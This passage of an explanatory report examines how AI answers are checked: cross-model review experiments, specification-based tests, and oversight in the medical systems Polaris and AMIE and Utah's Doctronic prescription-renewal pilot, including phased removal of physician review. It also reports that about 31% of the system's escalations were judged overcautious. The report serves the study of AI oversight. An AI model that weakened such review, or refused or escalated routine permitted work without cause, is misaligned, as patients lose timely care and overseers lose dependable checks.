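One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer, not merely a different one. In the texts where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but that difference could easily be chance.

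Song's study has other weaknesses. All the texts were in Korean and came from one generator. The program that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors used line numbers and Korean keywords, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Most of Claude's comments in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of them. The records of Claude's reviews omit its raw output, and Song excluded one set because its comments appeared inside the script that had written the files. Song also made the main comparison after collecting the data and used one of the better combinations of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

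Planted errors also differ from the mistakes a generator makes on its own. Claude may overlook a natural mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it knew enough to plant these errors deliberately. The study may therefore overstate how well same-model review would work in practice.

The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the material. Claude did best on programs, and GPT-5.4 on tutorials. Reviewers from other companies made some errors of their own. Judging by a keyword count, 136 of their 1,995 false alarms were claims that features or tools specific to the generator did not exist. A lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

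### Specifications as an outside reference

A different model may have learned something that the generator didn't, but its agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that review needs a reference outside the models, such as a specification of what a program must do. Without one, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself and with what the reviewer learned in training. If neither model learned a rule, neither can detect that the code breaks it.

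Zietsman tested this with small programs, each containing one planted bug. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a miscalculated leap year, in every review. It needed no outside reference to find them because such bugs are common in training text. The next set of bugs broke rules of particular professions. At first the code comments happened to state those rules, which gave Claude an informal specification to check the code against. After Zietsman removed the rules from the comments, Claude missed a bug in an interest-rate calculation in all five reviews.

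A third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model. Each reviewed five programs five times. One program broke the American medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed this bug every time, but an automated test that Zietsman had written from the rule caught it.

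Another bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five reviews, and the other three models never did. Claude's reviews all stated that the swapped figures were correct. Here a different model supplied the missing knowledge without a specification. But a majority vote among the four models would have approved the bug, and a developer would have needed the actual rule to find out that Gemini was right.

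The experiments are too small to show how often this happens. Zietsman also knew where the bugs were when writing the tests, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how well specifications work in ordinary use. A real specification can be wrong, out of date or missing the case in question. In the earlier anticoagulant example, a database that listed only the dose for most adults would confirm the double dose.

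Outside references are still worth using because an expert can inspect and correct a written rule, unlike a second model's opinion, and the correction then applies to every later check. In medicine and law, where a reviewer cannot run an answer to see if it works, drug databases and records of overruled cases can partly serve the purpose that tests serve in software.

### Checks that ordinary software can make

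Some comparisons with an outside reference don't need a language model. For example, a conventional program can search a court decision for a quotation, such as the false ones in *Farris*, and will give the same result every time.

| Part of an answer | What ordinary software can check | What still requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The words appear in the cited document | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
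| Citation | The document exists, and its title and date match a register | Whether it supports the claim |
| Legal authority | A database lists the case as overruled or the statute as repealed | Whether the authority applies to the client's situation |
| Drug dose | The amount is within the recorded limits for the patient's weight and kidney function | Whether the patient should take the drug |
| Calculation | The arithmetic is correct | Whether the formula is the right one |

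These programs make mistakes too. An exact search can reject a genuine quotation because of a changed comma or a badly scanned page. But such errors don't depend on what a language model learned in training, so these programs are much less likely than a second model to fail on the same items as the generator. However, they detect only the faults they were written to find.

A developer can run these checks first and then ask the reviewer model a narrower question, such as whether a particular passage supports a particular sentence. If the program cannot find the document, it should mark the claim as unresolved and send it to a person. If it treated every claim that did not fail as verified, it would approve claims whose documents it could not find.

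### How businesses check AI answers

Many people now rely on a second AI system for checking. Databox (2026), a company that sells business analytics software, surveyed business users about how they verify AI answers, and published the results in June. The users could name more than one method:

- 37% asked a different AI system the same question.
- 30% compared the answer with a number they already trusted.
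- 23% worked out the numbers again from the source data.
- 15% gave the same question to the same system again.
- 14% did nothing that they would call verification.

British managers also use AI to check AI outputs, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In a survey by the research company GWI, 81% of UK business leaders described AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading.

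Asking a different system can reveal a disagreement worth investigating, but the experiments above show how often two systems can agree on a false answer. Databox says that only working from the source data counts as real verification. That is slightly too strict, because a trusted number is also an outside reference if it is correct and measures the same thing.

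## Polaris and AMIE, medical systems that combine the controls

Medicine has many trusted references for checking an answer, including prescriptions, drug labels and treatment guidelines. The medical systems Polaris and AMIE use such references together with extra training and reviewer models. Polaris, from the American company Hippocratic AI, phones patients and talks to them on its own, but passes the call to a nurse if it detects certain problems. AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses and treatments. In a version that Google tested in 2025, a doctor had to approve any individual advice before patients received it.

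### How Hippocratic AI trained Polaris

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the company's system. It makes routine calls that do not involve diagnosis, for example to check on someone with heart failure after they leave hospital. A main model with 70 to 100 billion weights conducts the conversation. Specialist models of similar size follow the conversation and deal with matters such as medicines, laboratory results and hospital rules.

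Hippocratic AI first trained its models on care plans, medical manuals, drug databases and regulations, then fine-tuned them on simulated calls between nurses and actors playing patients with invented medical records. The company told the actors to make the calls difficult, for example by mispronouncing drug names or giving a blood-sugar reading when the nurse asked for blood pressure. Once the models could handle a call, they took over the nurse's part, and human nurses reviewed their replies and rewrote the poor ones.

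For RLHF, nurses ranked several replies at the same point in a call. The company asked them to rank first on medical safety and accuracy, then on empathy and style. If no reply was acceptable, the nurse wrote a better one, and the company used only comparisons in which the nurse's version ranked above the model's. It also discarded any pair in which the preferred reply was unacceptable. Without these rules, a nurse who ranked two replies with the same wrong dose would have taught the reward model to favour the more pleasant one.

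The nurses could also see the instructions that the specialist models had given the main model, such as the correct dose from the patient's record. Like Sparrow's raters, they could compare a reply with a reference instead of relying on memory. However, their rewrites had to follow the specialists' instructions, so the main model got little training in rejecting incorrect ones.

### One question about ibuprofen

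Suppose a patient with moderately severe kidney disease asks during a call whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Polaris handles the question in several steps:

1. At the start of the call, a privacy specialist has already checked the patient's name and date of birth. Until then, the main model's input contained no medical details that it could reveal to the wrong person.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the question into text.
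3. The specialist models all read the text at the same time. One of them picks out the word "ibuprofen".
4. The software looks up the patient's condition and a table, which physicians have approved, of over-the-counter drugs that people with that condition should avoid. Ibuprofen is in the table.
5. The software adds an instruction to the main model's input: the patient should not take ibuprofen because of their kidney disease.
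6. The main model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

If the patient had already been taking 800 milligrams six times a day, another medication model would compare the daily total of 4,800 milligrams with the limit of 3,200. The main model would then ask the patient to hold for a nurse. When a patient mentions a worrying symptom, one model detects it, a second tracks whether the patient has answered a set of follow-up questions, and a third decides whether to transfer the call.

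Polaris uses retrieval to answer questions about a hospital's rules. A specialist model rewrites the question, and the system sends the main model the three most similar passages from that hospital's documents. Mukherjee and colleagues chose retrieval over fine-tuning because the rules change and differ between hospitals.

The specialist models mostly act before the main model replies. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the specialists also double-check what the main model tells the patient, but in the published procedure no other model checks the reply before the patient hears it. A specialist that detects a mistake in the conversation can correct it only at a later turn. A full review of every reply would lengthen the pauses in a phone call.

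The specialists also share a weakness, because they all read the same transcript. If the speech software gets a drug name wrong, every specialist receives the error, however different the models are. Polaris asks the patient to clarify a name it doesn't recognise, but a misheard name that matches another real drug may not trigger that question.

One of the paper's examples contains an error that passed every control. A patient with kidney disease asks what to eat at a restaurant, and Polaris recommends limiting the meal to 450 calories and 135 grams of fat. But 135 grams of fat alone contain about 1,200 calories. The intended limit was probably 135 calories from fat, or 15 grams, which would be 30% of the meal's calories. Mukherjee and colleagues present this answer as better than GPT-4's. A simple program that multiplied the grams of fat by nine would have exposed the contradiction.

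### What the nurses and physicians reported

In the company's 2024 evaluation, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians played patients in about 3,475 calls and then filled in a questionnaire. Sixty randomly chosen nurses also had calls with human nurses following the same instructions. One question was whether the caller had received incorrect medical advice and how much harm it might do.

| Worst likely result of the advice | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
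|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.2% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 14.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Minor harm | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Severe harm | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

With this many calls, the two figures for severe harm mean that each group of raters reported it in roughly one call. The human nurses had none, but they made far fewer calls, so this does not show that they were safer.

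Polaris also scored higher for educating patients, by 88% to 78%, and slightly lower for the quality of the conversation. The callers knew they were talking to an AI system, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. They also had to notice errors while playing a part, so they may have missed some.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the specialists' tasks separately, with nurses or other reviewers judging each response. GPT-4 faced the same situations without specialist models.

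| Task (correct responses) | GPT-4 | Polaris | Human nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a stated dose with the prescription | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Judge whether an over-the-counter drug suits the patient's condition | 56% | 89% | 46% |
| Judge whether an over-the-counter dose is too high | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Work out an unclear drug name | 91% | 96% | Not tested |
| Compare a laboratory result with the normal range | 78% | 96% | 94% |
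| Answer a question about hospital rules | 36% | 86% | Not tested |

Polaris's advantage over GPT-4 was largest where the answer depended on a detailed reference. GPT-4 did slightly better at comparing a dose with the prescription, but it sometimes failed at simple comparisons. For example, it told a woman that her haemoglobin level of 16 was normal, then gave the upper limit for women as 15.5. Polaris still responded incorrectly in 18% of the tests on over-the-counter doses, although its medication specialist is meant to prevent such errors.

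These results do not show how much the specialists contributed, because Polaris differed from GPT-4 in its medical training, use of nurses' feedback and reference tables as well as its design. None of the reported comparisons removes one of these controls while keeping the others.

General models have improved since 2024, but specialist dose checkers may still be useful. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that the medical technology company Doximity found frequent dosing errors in general models and better results from its own checker. Doximity sells that checker, so this evidence also comes from a vendor.

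### The accuracy figures for later versions

In March 2025 Hippocratic AI released Polaris 3.0, which has 22 models and 4.2 trillion weights in total. The company's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* reports a "clinical accuracy" of 99.38%, compared with 98.75% for Polaris 2.0 and 96.79% for Polaris 1.0, but does not define the term. The Polaris 1.0 figure is probably an average of earlier ratings by nurses and physicians, because it lies between the shares of calls in which nurses (96.9%) and physicians (96.2%) reported nothing incorrect.

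If so, the share of calls in which raters noticed an error fell from 3.2% to 0.6%. That is a large improvement, but a million calls at the new rate would still include about 6,200 with a noticed error, most of them presumably harmless. That count would leave out errors the raters missed, and they may not have counted omissions as incorrect advice.

Polaris 3.0 added models that "triple check" laboratory results, medicines and decisions to involve a human. The company reports that transcription errors in drug names and numbers fell from 4.2% to 0.5%, and that the accuracy of answers from policy documents rose from 86.4% to 99.4%. The models all work from the same transcript, so better speech recognition reduces errors that extra specialist models could not have caught. But the company changed many parts at once and does not say how much each contributed to overall accuracy.

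All these figures come from Hippocratic AI, which hired the clinicians and ran the tests. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper from the company, reports that more than 7,000 clinicians had made over 500,000 test calls by 2026. The company also uses language models as raters and reviews past calls for safety problems. Testing at this scale helps find rare failures, but repeated tests by the same company do not replace an independent one.

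Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* has separate columns for the full system and for a main model alone. This comparison can show what the 31 supporting models add as a group, but not the separate effects of medical training, feedback, patient records or any single specialist model. The newest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, came out in November 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* that it has 7.4 trillion weights and a response delay of 278 milliseconds, which leaves very little time to review a finished reply.

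### AMIE's simulated patients and automatic critic

AMIE deals with diagnosis and treatment, which Polaris avoids. Google built the original version on PaLM 2 and fine-tuned it on transcripts of real and simulated consultations. In text conversations with actors playing patients, it diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a later version that could follow a patient over several visits and plan their treatment. The real transcripts had been a poor model for a text chat because they contained interruptions, notes about laughter and physical examinations. Google had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the old dialogues and generate new ones. For each invented patient, Gemini wrote a medical history, an outline of up to three visits, and then the conversations.

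Gemini also served as an automatic critic, evaluating each new conversation before Gemini revised it. A further check covered unsafe or unsupported advice, poor questioning, invented facts and faulty formatting, and Google discarded any dialogue that failed in even one category. It used the rest to fine-tune a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. This process can remove many bad examples with little human effort, but because Gemini was judging text that Gemini had written, it could miss the kinds of errors it makes itself and leave them in the training data.

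Google next trained the model with reinforcement learning, using preferences from both clinicians and Gemini. The human data included 470 comparisons of replies in a consultation and 1,473 comparisons of treatment advice for heart patients. In the heart cases, Google counted the human expert's advice as better by default. It also rewrote AMIE's advice in the experts' shorter style so that the reward model would not learn to prefer answers just because they were short.

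### Treatment plans from clinical guidelines

This version of AMIE has one part that talks to the patient and another that plans treatment using a collection of 627 British guideline documents. The planner writes up to five search queries and retrieves as many relevant documents as fit into 256,000 tokens. Meanwhile, it drafts four plans without the guidelines. It then combines the drafts into a final plan, with the full text of the retrieved guidelines in its input. The whole process takes about 80 seconds.

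Using full documents reduces the risk shown in the earlier anticoagulant example, where the search found the general rule but missed the exception in another passage. In tests, AMIE's search retrieved over 90% of the guidelines that experts had listed for a case. The software also restricts citations to documents the search has found, so AMIE can't cite an invented guideline, though the guideline it cites may not support the advice.

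It also can't guarantee a complete plan. The paper includes a plan for a patient with signs of an adrenal tumour that causes high blood pressure. The plan includes suitable hormone tests and cites its sources, but it omits genetic testing and does not address whether the patient's blood pressure is already an emergency. The paper acknowledges both gaps.

### Which parts of AMIE helped

Unlike the Polaris evaluation, this paper tests the effect of switching controls on and off. The researchers compared the original Gemini 1.5 Flash, their fine-tuned version and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each with and without the guideline planner, and with and without a procedure that makes the model reason in several steps before it replies. Each combination held three consultations with each of 100 simulated patients. The table gives the share of consultations that an automatic judge rated favourably.

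| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | Fine-tuned model alone | Fine-tuned, with planner | Fine-tuned, with planner and reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64% | 82% | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| Identifies the probable diagnosis | 88% | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Escalates care appropriately | 90% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 98% |
| Makes an appropriate treatment plan | 78% | 70% | 79% | 72% | 95% |

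Medical training improved the model's questioning but made its treatment plans worse. Adding the planner reversed that decline, but adding the reasoning procedure lowered the score again, leaving the complete system worse at planning treatment than the original model alone. The researchers suspect that the medical training weakened the model's ability to follow new instructions. They still used the complete system in their main study because good conversation mattered over several visits.

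The newer general model, which had no medical training or guidelines, beat the complete system on all four measures. Part of its lead may come from bias, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and judged the results. In a separate test, a Gemini judge preferred AI-written treatment plans to the experts' own plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons. Even so, a hospital that spends a year tuning a model may find that a newer general model does better without tuning.

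The test also varied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it does not separate their effects. The judge did not check whether the plans followed the guidelines. The results support testing the controls together, but doctors would need to confirm the sizes of the effects.

### Guardrailed AMIE

In most countries, only licensed professionals may give a patient a diagnosis or treatment plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues therefore built a version of AMIE that withholds individual advice until a doctor approves it (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). This version runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with detailed prompts for each stage. Its main controls are a reviewer model and the doctor.

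AMIE first asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it does not show the patient, and asks further questions to choose between them. The reviewer model checks each message for individual advice before it is sent and can rewrite it up to three times. If the patient asks whether they have cancer, AMIE acknowledges the worry but leaves the answer to the doctor.

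After the conversation, AMIE writes a medical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees the note and the message beside the full transcript and can edit both, but not the transcript. The doctor then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor doesn't have to be available during the conversation, so one doctor can review cases from many patients at convenient times.

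Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors in 60 invented medical cases. Each actor went through a case once each with AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a third group of doctors judged the results.

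AMIE avoided individual advice in 90% of cases, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and more often than the early-career doctors (72%). None of its lapses was a definite case of advice. It isn't always clear what counts as advice, though. For example, AMIE told one patient that a more detailed record of their blood pressure would be helpful, which could count as a recommendation. When three people labelled earlier AI conversations for such advice, they agreed on only 80% of the messages.

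AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. After the doctors' review, its first diagnosis was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the other clinicians. AMIE and both human groups scored lower on treatment. AMIE's plans contained 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers recommended, slightly more than the human plans. Language models graded both the diagnoses and the next steps.

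The conditions of the comparison favoured AMIE in some ways. The clinicians had no training in this workflow, which was unusual because doctors normally ask questions and give advice in the same conversation. Typing also suits a language model better than it suits most doctors. The study is stronger evidence that the approval system is practical than that AMIE outperforms doctors in normal consultations.

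### What the doctors changed

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation with a doctor had taken in an earlier Google study, though the two studies involved different doctors. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, the doctors said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

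Across all three groups, the doctors judged that about 40% of the sections needed a medically important edit, most often in the treatment plan. They added urgent tests, told patients to seek more immediate care and removed invented details. They also shortened AMIE's notes a lot, often by deleting its explanation of the diagnosis. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered facts about as often as the human ones. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

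The doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. But the independent judges considered the doctor's decision appropriate in only half the cases, and in 43% they thought the doctor had not edited the message properly. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They tended to improve the follow-up advice but worsen the choice of tests.

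Some of this may reflect honest disagreement between doctors. The reviewers also had no training with the system and could not contact the patient directly, and the judges' ratings did not capture every useful safety edit. It is also harder to improve a very good first draft than to make it worse. Still, the study gives no good evidence that the approval step made AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. The step's clearer benefit is that a licensed person decides what the patient receives and is accountable for it.

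An earlier experiment with AMIE was more encouraging. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, help from AMIE improved general cardiologists' plans for difficult heart cases 64% of the time and worsened them 3% of the time. The two findings are compatible because the heart study compared the doctor and AMIE together with the doctor alone, while the approval study compared them with AMIE alone. If AMIE is more accurate than the doctor on a task, the two together can do better than the doctor and still do worse than AMIE.

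### The clinic study of 100 patients

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tried AMIE with real patients who had booked appointments for new, non-emergency problems. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that 100 adults chatted with AMIE before their visit and 98 of them went on to attend. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

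*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used a different form of supervision. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm, if AMIE had seriously distressed the patient or if the patient asked to end it. AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses with patients, and the study concludes that it did so safely.

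The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. This is reassuring, but with only 100 patients, the true share of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit with 95% confidence), which would be serious in a large clinic. The result also depends on the supervisors recognising harmful advice.

Eight weeks later, researchers compared AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the patient's records. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75% and first in 56%. Other clinicians, who did not know who had written each plan, found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' doctors in the quality of diagnosis or the safety of treatment. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the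 chat.

The doctors had seen AMIE's summary before the visit, so their work was not fully independent of AMIE. If the summary influenced a doctor who then recorded a diagnosis without further tests, the records would make AMIE look more accurate. AMIE did tend to be more accurate in cases diagnosed without further tests than in those that a test or specialist had confirmed, but this could also be because easier cases need fewer tests. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam report that accuracy stayed high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, so the summary's influence on doctors is unlikely to explain the whole result.

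The study had no comparison group of similar patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE made care safer or better, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam do not claim that it did. Patients tended to be younger than the clinic's usual visitors. Their attitudes towards AI became more favourable after the chat. This is useful for adoption, but it could make some patients less likely to question a wrong answer.

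### Who has the last word

In an ordinary Polaris call, the main model determines what the patient hears. A nurse takes control only after Polaris transfers the call, so a danger that the models fail to detect never reaches the nurse. Guardrailed AMIE sends every case to a doctor, whether or not a model has detected a problem. This protects against missed escalations, but the doctor sees only what AMIE asked about and can still approve a bad plan. In the clinic study, patients received AMIE's suggestions before their doctor had considered them, though the doctor decided on the treatment.

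The difference partly suits the systems' tasks. A patient about to take ibuprofen needs a warning during the call, and waiting a day for a doctor's approval could do more harm than an occasional mistake. A cancer diagnosis or a new prescription can usually wait for a doctor. Some calls need a person for other reasons, such as emotional support. In *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, an episode of the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast, the company's chief executive described a hospice project in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

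Polaris has more evidence, from hundreds of thousands of test calls, but the callers were acting and the company that built Polaris designed and ran the evaluation. Google also tested its own system, AMIE. Its study of the guardrailed version used random assignment and reviewers who did not know the source of each note, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. But the study's 60 invented cases are far too few to measure a rare, serious harm.

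Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* states that more than 200 million live interactions confirm that Polaris performs as well in use as it did in simulations. Live use can reveal dropped calls, complaints and some wrong answers, but it can easily miss a patient who follows bad advice and becomes ill a week later, because the patient and their doctor may not connect the illness with the call. To find such harm, researchers would have to follow patients after their calls and compare them with similar patients called by human nurses.

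## Prescription renewals in Utah and error alerts in Kenya

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The system comes from Doctronic, an AI company with its own telehealth doctors. The pilot is meant to move in stages from a doctor approving every case, as in guardrailed AMIE, towards an arrangement closer to Polaris's. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, the roles are reversed, and clinicians make the decisions while a model warns them of possible errors.

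### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator to suspend a rule while a company tries out an AI product. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

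1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
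4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a patient on a drug or change a dose. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

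The system automatically escalates a case when the answers conflict, the case is too complex for the guidelines, or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The agreement also provides for a reviewer model that examines every conversation, but the results Utah has released concern human reviewers.

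Little evidence about renewals existed before the launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on refills first, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

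### Removing human review in stages

The original agreement reduced the physicians' role in three steps.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Only the first phase lets a physician stop a bad renewal. In the second, a physician may still reach the patient before the drug does harm. In the third, review mainly measures the system's performance. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average and would have a 35% chance of containing none.

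The first phase also covers too few cases to detect rare dangers. If physicians found no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Another 1,000 cases without a dangerous renewal would lower that limit to about 0.24%. Both limits assume that the physicians recognise every dangerous renewal.

Utah later tightened the first step. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly for blood-pressure tablets, could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

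The agreement lists how often the AI and physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Utah has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment. In the first stage of those pilots, two physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to advance only after physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops. After a severe adverse event, the system returns to full human review. This is an important part of any phased plan because a system that performed well on its first patients may do worse after a software update or with different patients.

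### The first five months

Utah published results in May, while physicians were still reviewing every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% overcautious.

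Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals, and the first physician hesitated over six or seven of them. The system escalated the other 28, about 19 of them for good reason. If the physicians were right each time, it caught about three-quarters of the requests that needed a person. This share is its recall, the measure used earlier for CriticGPT, and it matters more to patients than the 91%.

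When the first physician withheld approval, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Counting these as successes raises the system's recall to about 90%. But because the second physicians saw just the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. A fair test would also give them a sample of the renewals that the first physician had approved.

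Both articles report percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Even with 250 cases, the 91% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. Utah has since started an independent review.

The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a bleeding ulcer and the chatbot did not discover it, the physician could approve the same dangerous renewal as the AI. High agreement is good evidence that the system draws reasonable conclusions from its information, but it doesn't show that the information is complete. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the same caution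 applies to that finding.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

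Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary escalations, but the system would also approve more requests that need a physician unless it got better at identifying them. The state said it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

### Which record should a renewal rest on?

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin, a diabetes drug, every three months for two years, but it does not reliably show that a blood test last week found failing kidneys, which can make metformin unsafe. A renewal can match the label, the database and the patient's own account, and so be grounded in the sense used earlier, but still be wrong because those sources omit the test result.

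Critics wanted Doctronic to consult the patient's full electronic health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) concedes much of their argument. A health record may contain laboratory trends, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, drug reactions and hospital letters. It can also show that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. The memorandum describes the health record as a clinical narrative and Surescripts as a fill record.

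The office considered three policies. The first would forbid an AI renewal unless Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth visit. The second would require Doctronic to recommend these steps, let patients refuse them, and record their reasons for refusing. The third would leave the pilot unchanged. The office chose the second.

Its main argument was that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than Doctronic has. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from their own records without reaching the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen, and clinicians in busy practices may approve queued requests with little individual review. A strict rule would also exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These patients may be the most likely to run out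 of medicine, and going without it also causes harm.

The office acknowledges in its memorandum that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also acknowledges that a health record is most useful in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's drugs treat. A low standard in other channels is a reason to expect similar risks from Doctronic only if those channels handle similar patients and the chatbot's questions replace what a clinician would notice.

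The office's second argument was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not fully support this, because it includes metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of why kidney tests matter, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust according to blood tests.

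The memorandum proposes extra safeguards for some of the remaining drugs, which also weakens the argument. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 and reassess kidney function, and Doctronic would need current laboratory values before releasing the drug.

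Those rules would help with errors like the one in the earlier anticoagulant example, in which nobody supplied the kidney exception. They tie the renewal to a measured fact instead of relying on the patient to know it. Even a complete health record would not solve every such problem, because it can be out of date or contain an old diagnosis, and the system can overlook the relevant line in a long file.

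### The medical board's demand to stop

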